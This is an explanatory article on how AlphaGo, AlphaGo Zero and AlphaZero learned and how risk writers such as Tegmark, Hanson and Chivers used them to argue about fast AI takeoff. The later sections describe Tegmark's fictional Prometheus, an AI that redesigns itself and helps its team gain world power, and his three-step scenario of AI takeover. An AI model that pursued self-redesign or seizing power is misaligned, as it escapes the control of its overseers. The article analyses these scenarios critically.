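# AlphaGo and AlphaZero as evidence for sudden jumps in AI: what risk writers of the late 2010s claimed and how it has held up

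## What did AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero do, and how did they learn?

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In October 2015 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional player on the full-sized board without a handicap. In October 2017 DeepMind announced a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which reached a far higher level without learning from any human games. AlphaZero followed in December 2017 and applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. All three programs combine neural networks, which suggest moves and evaluate positions, with a search through possible sequences of moves.

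The programs soon became evidence in an argument about how abruptly AI in general might advance. The physicist Max Tegmark, the science journalist Tom Chivers and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, all drew lessons from them. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researchers Miles Brundage and Paul Christiano disputed some of those lessons. Much of the disagreement is about what DeepMind gave the programs to start with, what they learned alone, how long the learning took, and which opponents DeepMind measured them against.

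### Go, and why older search methods failed at it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player who occupies every empty point next to an enemy group removes that group from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White moves second and gets extra points to compensate (7.5 in DeepMind's matches), and the half point makes a draw impossible.

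Go's rules are short, but the game is hard for a computer because they allow so many possible games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the 2016 *Nature* paper that introduced AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues estimate the number of move sequences as b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the length of a game. For chess, b is about 35 and d about 80, which gives roughly 10^123 sequences. For Go, b is about 250 and d about 150, which gives roughly 10^360.

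No machine can search either tree to the end. Chess programs instead look some moves ahead and score the positions they reach with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up material, king safety, pawn structure and other features. They assume that each side will pick its best option, and they use a technique called alpha–beta pruning to skip branches that cannot change the choice. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way.

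In Go, the difficulty was writing an evaluation function, which scores a position. Every stone is worth the same on its own, so counting pieces gives a program very little information, and whether a large group lives or dies may depend on a few stones on the far side of the board. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist found rules of thumb that worked. Searching further ahead does not help much without a usable score for the positions where the search stops.

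Programmers found a partial workaround in the mid-2000s with Monte Carlo tree search. The program evaluates a position by playing it out to the end many times with fast, partly random moves, called rollouts, and counting the wins. It then concentrates on the moves that are doing well, searching them more deeply than the others. This method brought Go programs to strong amateur level. Crazy Stone, one of the best before AlphaGo, had reached amateur 6 dan on an online Go server, still well below professional level.

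### The match record

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion, ranked 2 dan on a professional scale that runs to 9. They played in London on 5–9 October 2015, and AlphaGo won all five formal games. They also played five informal games at a faster pace, and Fan Hui won two of them. DeepMind kept the match quiet until the *Nature* paper came out in late January 2016.

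Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, was a much harder test. He lost 4–1 to a stronger version of AlphaGo in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. Two moves from the match became famous. AlphaGo's 37th move in game two put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where a professional would hardly ever have played it, and commentators at first thought it was a mistake. DeepMind later reported that the part of the program trained on human games had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand. In game four, Lee played an unexpected move 78, AlphaGo responded badly, and Lee won. No other human won an official game against the program.

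In January 2017 a version called AlphaGo Master played top professionals online and won all 60 games. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player at the time, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China. DeepMind's later results came from programs playing other programs.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo ("AlphaGo Fan") | Fan Hui | 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo ("AlphaGo Lee") | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
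| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | leading professionals, online | 60–0 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie | 3–0 |
| Published October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 |
| Published October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| Preprint December 2017 | AlphaZero | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training | 60–40 |

Match scores say little about how large a gap is once one side wins nearly everything, so DeepMind also reported Elo ratings. The Elo scale turns a difference between two ratings into an expected score:

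P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Equal ratings give 50%. If A stands 200 points above B, the exponent is −0.5, 10^−0.5 is about 0.32, and A should win about 76% of the games; a lead of 400 points gives 91%. Only differences count, so someone has to fix the scale by giving at least one player a rating from outside. (DeepMind's papers print the formula with the natural exponential instead of a power of ten. Their own example, 75% for a gap of 200 points, fits only the power of ten.)

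### How the original AlphaGo worked

Silver and colleagues built the 2015 program in four stages, and human games went in at the start.

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for every legal move. It learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions in 160,000 games on the KGS Go server. On positions it had not seen, it predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work by other groups. DeepMind also trained a much cruder policy for rollouts, which predicted the human's move only 24.2% of the time but took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full network.

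In the next stage, self-play, a copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. This is reinforcement learning, which trains by reward instead of by example, and the only reward was the result of the game. After a day of self-play, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only to imitate humans. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, while choosing each move directly from its own output, without search.

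The value network addressed the old problem of evaluating positions. It takes a position and outputs one number, an estimate of who will win. The team first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same outcome. The team then had the self-play network generate 30 million new games and trained the value network on one position from each. Its error on new positions was now almost the same as on those it had trained on (0.234 against 0.226), whereas before it had been much higher (0.37 against 0.19).

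Finally, they combined the parts in a Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network narrowed the search to plausible moves. At the end of each line of play, the program averaged the value network's estimate and the result of one fast rollout, with equal weight. After thousands of these simulations, it played the move it had examined most often.

AlphaGo's strength depended on combining its parts. On a single machine, the full program rated 2,890 on DeepMind's scale. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without rollouts, and the policy network alone, with no search, rated 1,517. Crazy Stone, an existing Go program, rated 1,929 in the same tournament. The policy network was good at imitating human moves, but it needed search and evaluation to surpass Crazy Stone. The single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

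In 2016, AlphaGo still gained something from human games that self-play could not replace. Its search worked better with the policy network trained to imitate humans than with the one strengthened by self-play, although the second would have beaten the first in a direct game. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans pick from a varied set of promising moves, which gives the search more options to explore, while the reinforcement-trained network concentrated on a single best move.

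The version that beat Lee Sedol had already partly changed this. Its designers trained its value network on fast games that AlphaGo played using search. They repeated this several times, so that a better program produced better games to learn from.

### AlphaGo Zero: search as the teacher

AlphaGo Zero relies on that idea alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2017) describes a single neural network in place of two. Its inputs are the current board position, the last few positions and the colour to move. It outputs move probabilities p and a value v between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). The network's weights start at random, and the system uses no human games or rollouts.

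A search that looks ahead from a network's suggested moves will usually find a better move than the network's first guess, so the network can be trained to match the search. The program plays a game against itself, running a search before every move. For each position it stores the search's final move probabilities, π, and when the game is over it also stores the result, z. Training then moves the network's own move probabilities, p, towards π and its predicted result, v, towards z. The next searches use the improved network, so they start from better guesses and produce better move probabilities to train on.

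The game result, z, keeps the network from merely confirming its own estimates, because the rules of Go decide who won a finished game regardless of what the network predicted. In the first hours of training, those estimates are noise, and the scores of finished games are the only real information in the system.

Inside the search, every move a from a position s carries a few running numbers: P, the probability that the network gave it; N, how often the search has tried it; and Q, the average value of the positions that those tries led to. At each step down the tree the program selects the move with the highest Q + U, where

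U(s, a) = k · P(s, a) · √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

and k is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. U is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has neglected. It shrinks as N grows, so that in the long run the measured value Q decides.

As an invented example, suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has made 100 visits, and k is 1. The square root of 100 is 10, so the bonus for move A is 0.60 × 10 / 81, or about 0.07. The bonuses for the other two moves are calculated the same way.

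| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The program tries B next because it has looked at B much less than A, even though A has the better record. It follows B down the tree, applying the same rule at each position, until it reaches one it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position once, and the program passes the value back up the path. If the value is −0.35, which is bad for the player choosing between A, B and C, B's average, now over 20 visits, drops to 0.41 and its total to about 0.55, so the next visit goes to A.

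AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 of these probes for each move in training, in about 0.4 seconds. If the example stopped here, with 80, 20 and 1 visits, the search probabilities π would be 79% for A, 20% for B and 1% for C, compared with the network's first guess of 60%, 30% and 10%. The network would then be trained to match the new figures. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picked each move at random in proportion to these probabilities, to keep the games varied. After that, it took the most visited move. It also added random noise to the starting probabilities so that the search would occasionally try even moves with a very low P.

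The training target takes the form of a loss function, a number that training tries to make small:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how far the predicted result was from the real one. If the network had output v = 0.4 and the player went on to win (z = 1), the term would be 0.36. The middle term is the cross-entropy between the search's move probabilities and the network's, which is smallest when the two agree. With the figures above it is about 0.67, and it would be about 0.55 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term penalises large weights θ to discourage the network from memorising its training games. Its constant c was very small (0.0001).

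As a further safeguard, the program tested each new version of the network in 400 games against the best version so far. The new version had to win more than 55% of these games before the program used it to generate training games.

### What the AlphaGo Zero experiment found

In its main run of about three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, or about 19 a second. It passed AlphaGo Lee's strength after 36 hours, whereas DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Lee over several months. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues matched the two under the conditions of the Seoul match, with two hours of thinking time for each side, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none. It ran on one machine with 4 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 spread over many machines.

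Sample games from the run show that the program learned in roughly the way people do. At three hours it focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of life and death and of territory, and at 70 hours it played balanced games with several fights going on at once. During training it rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variants. But it learned ladders late, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things a human beginner learns.

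The strength curve rose smoothly, without the collapses that earlier work had led researchers to expect. DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), likewise describes a small improvement in each round. The training run was short, but it contained no sudden leap.

A second instance, with a network twice as deep, trained for about 40 days and 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. The ratings from the 2017 paper put the family in order:

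| Program | Where training started | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | random play | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | random play | 3,055 |

The last row shows that without search, the finished network rated slightly below the program that beat Fan Hui. Looking ahead during the game added more than 2,100 points. DeepMind had produced a network and a search that improved together during training, and the network alone accounted for only part of the system's strength.

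The highest ratings on this scale may not be comparable to human ratings, because programs that mostly play related programs earn inflated ratings. Silver and colleagues included the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players, but those matches are weak support for a rating of 5,185. The differences between programs are better supported. A lead of 327 points implies that AlphaGo Zero should beat Master 87% of the time, and it won 89 games out of 100.

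The table also shows that most of AlphaGo Zero's gain over AlphaGo Lee came before the human games were dropped. Master used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games and it kept the handcrafted inputs and the rollouts. It was already 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero, which dropped all three, was a further 327 points higher. The network design is a good candidate for the cause of the larger gain. When the team compared designs on a fixed set of games, switching to a more modern residual network (a type from image recognition that makes very deep networks trainable) added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

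Master and AlphaGo Zero differed in several ways at once, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of human data. The team ran a cleaner test of pure imitation by training a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human moves only. This network started out stronger than the self-taught one and remained better at predicting professionals' moves (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-taught player overtook it in strength within the first 24 hours of training. Imitation alone seems to limit how strong a Go program can get, but learning from human games before moving on to self-play did not hold Master back very much.

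### AlphaZero: the same method in three games

AlphaGo Zero still relied on a few facts about Go beyond the rules. For instance, because a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected, it could turn each training position into eight. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed this feature in their December preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They also had the network predict an expected result instead of a chance of winning, to allow for draws, and they updated one network continuously without the 55% test. They used the same settings for all three games, apart from the amount of exploration noise, but trained a separate network for each.

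Chess was a different test from Go because specialists had refined chess programs for decades, and those programs had been superhuman for twenty years. In the preprint, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the leading chess engine, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Against the shogi champion program Elmo, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two, using 5,000 TPUs to generate its training games.

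A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a larger test in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the peer-reviewed version in *Science*. The preprint had given each program one minute a move. Now each side had three hours for the game plus 15 seconds a move, Stockfish ran on the processor setup of the computer chess championship, and they played 1,000 games. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong library of opening moves. AlphaZero therefore still beat Stockfish when Stockfish had better conditions, though the many draws make the result much less lopsided than the 100–0 in Go.

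AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish even though it examined only about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. It won because its neural network focused the search on the most promising moves.

AlphaZero took longer to master Go than the few hours often given in popular accounts. It passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours according to the preprint, and after 30 hours according to the *Science* paper, which gives full training times of 13 days for Go and 9 hours for chess. The *Science* paper also reports that AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, but this was the smaller version of that program, not the one that had trained for 40 days. AlphaZero added breadth, and *Learning to Play* calls it the first demonstration that a game program can be general and strong at the same time.

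### What the method needs

"Without human knowledge" has a precise meaning in these papers, and Silver and colleagues are careful to list what AlphaGo Zero did receive. It had the complete rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game. Its network had an input shaped like a 19 × 19 board, and its training used the board's symmetries. They describe the approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, meaning games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both see everything. Four requirements follow from how the loop works:

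- Known rules. The search has to know which moves are possible in a position it has only imagined.
- A perfect simulator. Each imagined move must lead to exactly the position it would lead to on a real board, and the simulator must be fast and cheap enough for millions of games.
- Full information. The search starts from the true state of the game. A poker player, who cannot see the other hands, has no such starting point.
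- A clear winner. The result z has to be beyond dispute, because every correction to the network's judgement traces back to it.

Having exactly two opposed players also helps. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so the practice is never too hard or too easy to learn from, and nobody has to design a course of lessons.

Few activities outside games meet all of these conditions. Nobody can replay a business negotiation 4.9 million times, for example, or score its outcome beyond dispute. Silver and Hassabis were fairly measured in 2017, when they hoped that similar techniques would help with other "structured problems" such as protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials.

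### Five claims about suddenness

Writers debated what these results meant for AI beyond Go, and used several terms that need defining. A discontinuity is progress far above the past trend, measured by how many years of progress at the earlier rate happen at once. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman within days to months. Others expect this transition to take years or decades. "Foom", a term from a long-running debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, is a fast takeoff in which one small project's AI outgrows the rest of the world. The mechanism usually proposed for foom is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain makes the next one easier.

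AlphaGo Zero's training loop looks a little like recursive self-improvement, since a better player generates better games to learn from. But the loop improved only how well the system played. Engineers set the learning algorithm, the network's design and the hardware, and the loop did not change them.

When people cite the Go programs as evidence for sudden jumps, they may mean any of five things:

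1. AlphaGo surprised forecasters.
2. Playing strength broke its earlier trend.
3. Training took only days.
4. One laboratory got far ahead of all the others.
5. Human knowledge proved unnecessary.

These claims are logically independent, and they need different evidence.

How surprising AlphaGo's win over a professional was depends on what people had predicted, and when. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2016 that people had believed such a win to be "at least a decade away". They cite three works for this, but two date from 2000 and 2002, and a forecast of at least a decade from either year would have been correct. Only the third, a *Wired* article from 2014, could show that a forecast was wrong. Even a wrong forecast may tell us more about the forecasters than about the pace of the technology.

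Determining whether DeepMind's programs broke the trend in Go ratings requires ratings of Go programs from well before 2015 and a decision about whether to compare programs on equal hardware. The gaps between DeepMind's own versions are not enough to show this.

The claim about days is true of AlphaGo Zero's training run, which started from random moves and within 36 hours surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Development was slower. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui fifteen months before its Master version won 60 online games and about two years before the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, and in those two years the engineers redesigned nearly every part of the system. The length of a training run also depends partly on how many machines share the work. Whether Go resembles a fast takeoff depends heavily on whether one measures training time or development time.

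DeepMind's papers provide strong evidence that it led other groups in 2015, when AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against rival programs. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win in 2017 was against an earlier DeepMind program, so it doesn't measure that lead. Only the work of other groups can show how long the lead lasted and what it would have cost to close it.

The last claim holds for Go in the sense used in the 2017 paper, which is that the program learned without human games or advice about good play. Applying the claim to AI in general requires assuming that the rules, a simulator and an undisputed winner will also be available in other domains, or that something else can take their place.

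## What did Life 3.0 and Tom Chivers's book take from the Go results?

Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, a popular book on the future of AI, came out in August 2017, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol but two months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Tegmark therefore could not use the two results that make progress in Go look most abrupt, AlphaGo Zero's 36 hours of training and its use of no human games. He drew mostly a lesson about forecasting from AlphaGo, and his case for a fast takeoff rests on other arguments.

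### AlphaGo as a surprise

Tegmark discusses AlphaGo in a chapter on the near future. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had told him that he and many colleagues had recently had a "holy shit!" moment, when they saw AI do something they had not expected for many years. Tegmark describes three recent moments of his own, prompted by a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from only the colours on the screen and the score, by AlphaGo, and by the 2016 upgrade of Google Translate.

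Tegmark writes that most Go pundits thought machines would need another decade to beat the best humans. He adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil have stressed how hard it can be to see AI breakthroughs coming, and he illustrates the point with five statements by Lee Sedol. Lee first expected to win by "a near landslide", then said he had heard that AlphaGo was getting stronger but was confident that he could win at least this time. He was very surprised after the first game and speechless after the second, and he felt powerless after the third.

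Tegmark dates the first statement to October 2015. That is probably a slip, because DeepMind kept the match against Fan Hui quiet until late January 2016, and Lee could hardly have judged the program's level before then. More likely, Lee was speaking in early 2016 about how AlphaGo had played in October. That would explain his mistake, because the version he faced in March was much stronger. DeepMind later rated it 595 points above the October version, which means it should win about 97% of games between the two. Lee's statements show how quickly a forecast based on published games can go out of date. They are weaker evidence about AI in general, since Lee was a player judging his own chances and couldn't see what DeepMind's engineers had done in the five months since October.

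AlphaGo also mattered to Tegmark personally, because he counts intuition and creativity among his core human traits and thinks AlphaGo displayed both. He uses "intuition" to mean something like recognising that a position is strong without being able to explain why, as human experts do. A neural network that labels a photograph as a cat does something similar. His example of creativity is move 37 in the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line. Early in a game, players usually prefer the third line, which helps them take territory along the side, or the fourth, which gives influence towards the centre. About fifty moves later, a fight that had started in the lower left corner spread and connected with AlphaGo's stone, and Tegmark credits this with winning the game.

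From this he concludes that deep learning combined with the logic of older search methods can produce unsurpassed strategy. Since Go is one of the ultimate strategy games, he writes, AI is now ready to challenge or help the best human strategists in investment, politics and war. He concedes that human psychology, missing information and chance complicate such problems, but answers that poker programs have already shown that all three difficulties can be overcome. This reply is fair but limited, because a poker program, like AlphaGo, has the full rules, can practise on millions of simulated games, and learns for certain who won. A government planning a war has none of these advantages, so the step from Go to politics needs more support. His claim is also about how widely the method applies, and it implies nothing about how fast AI would reach that point.

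Tegmark warns readers against treating the three examples as sudden jumps in an otherwise stagnant field. He says he has seen "fairly steady progress for a long time", and that the media report a breakthrough whenever this progress crosses a threshold and makes some striking new application possible. Steady progress in Go could easily have looked like a breakthrough. A program that gains the same number of rating points every year will lose to professionals for a long time and then beat all of them within a few years, so its steady improvement would produce a sudden burst of headlines.

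Tegmark makes the first of the five claims about suddenness, that AlphaGo surprised forecasters. His remark about steady progress suggests he doubts the second, that playing strength broke its earlier trend. He seems to doubt the fourth too, since he writes that competing research groups often weren't far behind the companies in his examples. AlphaGo could not support the third or the fifth because, as he correctly says, it learned partly from human games. He comes closest to the fifth when he describes DeepMind's Atari program, which started as a blank slate. It practised 49 games and outplayed human testers at 29. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a brick wall, it found that it could drill a hole through one side and let the ball score points behind the wall, a trick its programmers had not known. Tegmark thought the result mattered mainly because the learning technique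 was completely general.

### After AlphaGo Zero

Tegmark's colleagues took up the fifth claim on the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark helped to found, published *DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero Becomes Go Champion Without Human Assistance* (2017) that day. The article introduced AlphaGo as "only the beginning" and repeated DeepMind's statement that the limits of human knowledge no longer constrained the technique.

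The French translation of *Life 3.0* shows no such update. The AlphaGo passage that its publisher, Dunod, put online does not mention AlphaGo Zero. The only substantive change is that "most Go pundits" became "plusieurs experts" (several experts), a weaker claim.

In an episode of Arizona State University's Ask Biologist podcast, also titled *Life 3.0*, Tegmark said that AlphaZero had crushed the world's best chess players and, more interestingly, the researchers who had spent over 30 years handcrafting chess software. The second claim is better supported, since AlphaZero beat Stockfish, which relied on handcrafted techniques that specialists had refined for decades, although most of the games were draws. The first is loose, because DeepMind's published chess matches were against other programs. Tegmark also said that only a few years earlier people had thought Go would take decades, though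 in his book he had given the expected wait as one decade.

In the same interview he cautioned that no machine yet had the broad intelligence of a child, who can get good at anything given enough time. He said a child who has seen one cat can recognize others, while an AI system needs a great many pictures.

### The opening story and the case for a fast takeoff

*Life 3.0* begins with a short story about the Omegas, a secretive team inside a technology company who have built an AI called Prometheus. It lags far behind people in many areas but is extraordinarily good at programming AI systems. The team launches it at nine o'clock on a Friday morning. It is slightly worse than they are at this programming but vastly faster, and it does the equivalent of thousands of person-years of work. By ten it has redesigned itself once. The fifth version, at two in the afternoon, far exceeds the team's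 benchmarks. By nightfall, the tenth version is good enough to earn money on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. It can do about half the types of work on offer and earns more than two dollars for every dollar spent on computing. On Sunday night the team watches Prometheus's first animated film. Gaining world power takes many years, because the Omegas insist on staying in control.

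Tegmark's story may remind readers of AlphaGo Zero, which also went from random play to superhuman strength over a day or two. But the story came first, and the two cases differ in important ways.

| | Prometheus (fiction) | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | a copy of much of the web | the rules of Go |
| What changes | the AI's own software | the weights of a network that engineers designed |
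| What it gets better at | designing AI, then other skills | Go |
| Who redesigns it | Prometheus | DeepMind's engineers |
| Time | ten versions in a day | 36 hours of training to pass AlphaGo Lee, after two years of development |

In *Life 3.0*, Prometheus redesigns itself four times in five hours. The Go programs did not redesign themselves, so their training times are no evidence that an AI could do this.

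Tegmark wrote the story to show that intelligence alone was what mattered, not as a forecast. He thought people were too focused on robots. He told Ask A Biologist that the story was the first part of the book he wrote, and that he had meant it for the fourth chapter until his editor suggested opening with it.

The argument behind the story is in that fourth chapter. Tegmark breaks an AI takeover of the world into three steps: build human-level AGI, use it to create superintelligence, and then use or unleash the superintelligence to take over. The speed comes from the second step, which draws on an argument the British mathematician Irving Good made in 1965. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, which could design better ones again.

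Tegmark pictures the abilities of computers as a rising sea. People improve the machines until the water reaches the level of AI design, and after that machines improve machines. He can believe in both steady progress and a possible explosion because the steady progress comes before that threshold. The Go results therefore matter very little to the argument. If AlphaGo had arrived exactly when the trend predicted, Good's reasoning would be just as strong, and if AlphaGo broke the trend, human engineers were still making the improvements.

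However, Good's argument alone does not imply a takeoff within days. Tegmark's own example of a technology used to improve itself is computing, in which engineers use each generation of machines to build the next. The cost of information technology has halved roughly every two years for about a century, which has changed the world, but at a pace that people could follow and plan for. The speed depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Ten doublings multiply performance by about a thousand, and at two years each they take 20 years. If each of Prometheus's redesigns were a doubling, ten of them would take about half a day at its early pace of 75 minutes a round.

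An estimate elsewhere in the book would help explain how the rounds could be so short. The roboticist Hans Moravec calculated that a computer needs about a billion operations a second to match a human retina, and that the whole brain does about ten thousand times as much work. That gives 10^13 operations a second, roughly what a $1,000 computer could manage in 2015. If the estimate is right, the hardware for AGI already exists and the missing part is software, which an AI could rewrite without waiting for a new chip factory. Tegmark concludes only that lack of hardware is no longer a strong argument against AGI, and says that nobody yet knows how much computation AGI would need.

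None of these premises comes from Go. Good wrote half a century before AlphaGo, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, more than a year before AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui.

### Hanson's objections and Tegmark's answer

Robin Hanson, who had been arguing with Yudkowsky about fast takeoffs for years, was unimpressed by the case. His 2017 review on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, sets out what something like the story would require. There would have to be a simple, general design, still undiscovered, that let a computer become far more intelligent in the abstract before it got better at most particular tasks. The computer would then have to learn each particular skill with only modest data and hardware. Hanson writes that people do not learn like this. Students mostly learn specific skills and transfer them badly. A month after a lecture, even with strong incentives,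 they struggle with an exam question that differs slightly from what they were taught.

The Go programs would be weak evidence for Tegmark's argument here, because their general learning method produced skill in only one game at a time. AlphaGo Zero got better at Go only by playing Go, and DeepMind had to train AlphaZero separately for each of its three games.

Hanson also points to history, in which technology has mostly improved gradually and teams have usually had only modest leads over their rivals. He quotes Tegmark's remark about steady progress as an admission that AI has so far followed the same pattern. The closest precedent he can think of for a sudden gain in general ability is early humans learning to talk, reason and copy each other. Even that was not sudden, and humans then took roughly a million years to dominate the planet.

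He then collects the passages he considers the core of Tegmark's argument, none of which mentions Go. In one, Tegmark argues that a team whose AI took off within days could gain a decisive advantage before anyone had time to copy it, but that other companies would catch up if the takeoff lasted decades. Hanson replies that this is little help in judging how likely a team is to find such a fast way to grow. In another, Tegmark suspects that there are simpler ways to build a human-level thinking machine than the one evolution found, and Hanson sees no reason to give this suspicion much weight. Hanson may be expecting too much of that passage, because Tegmark is only disputing the idea that the first AGI will be a copy of a human brain. But if the passage was never meant to support a fast takeoff, the book has even less support for one than Hanson thought.

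Leonardo Impett's "Prometheus Wired", in the *New Left Review*, makes the related complaint that Tegmark dismisses the practical difficulties an engineer would face in building a superintelligence and treats the laws of physics as the only limit. DeepMind spent two years rebuilding AlphaGo, which is a good example of the work that the Omegas skip once Prometheus is running.

Tegmark's best answer, already in his book, is that he explores the fastest scenarios first because we need to understand them well enough to take precautions in time, unless we can convince ourselves that they are extremely unlikely. They may not be the most likely scenarios. He says they mainly show how clueless we are about what will happen, and he acknowledges a major controversy over whether a fast takeoff is likely at all. He also argues that trial and error stops being an acceptable approach to safety once a single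 accident could outweigh all of a technology's benefits. People could invent the fire extinguisher after a few bad fires, but he thinks they might not get a second attempt with a sufficiently powerful AI.

Hanson doubts that there is a general trend towards needing more precautions in advance. In his view, excessive regulation arguably killed nuclear power, one of Tegmark's examples. But they mainly disagree about the burden of proof. Hanson wants a positive reason to believe that AI will depart from the usual pattern, while Tegmark wants a positive reason to rule that out.

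AlphaGo does support Tegmark a little on this point. If well-informed people misjudged a Go program so badly, their confidence that a fast takeoff won't happen deserves less trust. The same goes for people who are confident that it will. One surprise in a board game also doesn't let us estimate how large the remaining risk is. Readers can accept everything Tegmark writes about Lee Sedol whether they put the chance of a fast takeoff at one in a thousand or one in three.

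### Tom Chivers and the rationalists

Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) is mainly about the rationalists, a community that formed around the website LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writing there, and their fear that AI will destroy humanity. The title comes from Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but can use your atoms for something else. In *Book Review*, an October 2019 post on his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Chivers spoke in person with many of the community's notable figures, though Yudkowsky agreed only to answer technical questions by Skype. Chivers replied that Aaronson had clearly understood what the book was meant to do.

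Aaronson does not mention Go, and neither do two other reviewers who discuss the book at some length. He comes closest when he lists, among the questions Chivers tries to answer, whether the dramatic advances in machine learning over the past decade change the outlook. If Chivers used DeepMind's programs to argue for a sudden jump, none of the three reviewers reported it, so their reviews are not enough to credit him with any of the five claims.

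The reviewers say more about the general argument that one AI could take over, which is made by the people Chivers writes about. A LessWrong book review by someone who has mostly been an insider of the movement since 2012 says that Chivers covers nearly all of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's claims that a lay reader can follow. The reviewer's one complaint on this subject is that Chivers gives only "vague hints" about why other AIs could not stop a single bad one. Many leading rationalists believe that the first AI to cross some threshold, such as human-level intelligence, will gain a decisive advantage over the others. The reviewer calls this controversial but adds that it might be true even without foom, for instance if a system built up an unbeatable lead over several years. Readers would need the missing explanation to judge whether one laboratory's lead in Go could be repeated with AGI.

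Chivers is less settled in his position than the rationalists. According to Aaronson, much of the book is a personal attempt to work out how seriously to take the danger, including whether Chivers should worry about his own two children. David Wood, who writes about the future of technology, similarly says in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World* (2019) that Chivers voices his own conflicting ideas while making clear that the rationalist community deserves much more attention.

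Chivers reports in his book that Holden Karnofsky, who directs charitable funding towards AI safety, wants governments and companies to sign treaties under which outsiders would examine any AGI design before its makers switched it on. The LessWrong reviewer objects that this assumes very few launches, as with the first moon landing or the first atomic bomb. The history of software suggests there would be hundreds of attempts that look as if they might succeed, and perhaps millions of occasions when a developer turns on a new version with some hope that it will work. The same objection applies to the Friday-morning launch of Prometheus. AlphaGo Zero had no such launch, since it improved through a long series of small steps.

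## What did Yudkowsky, Hanson and other online writers argue?

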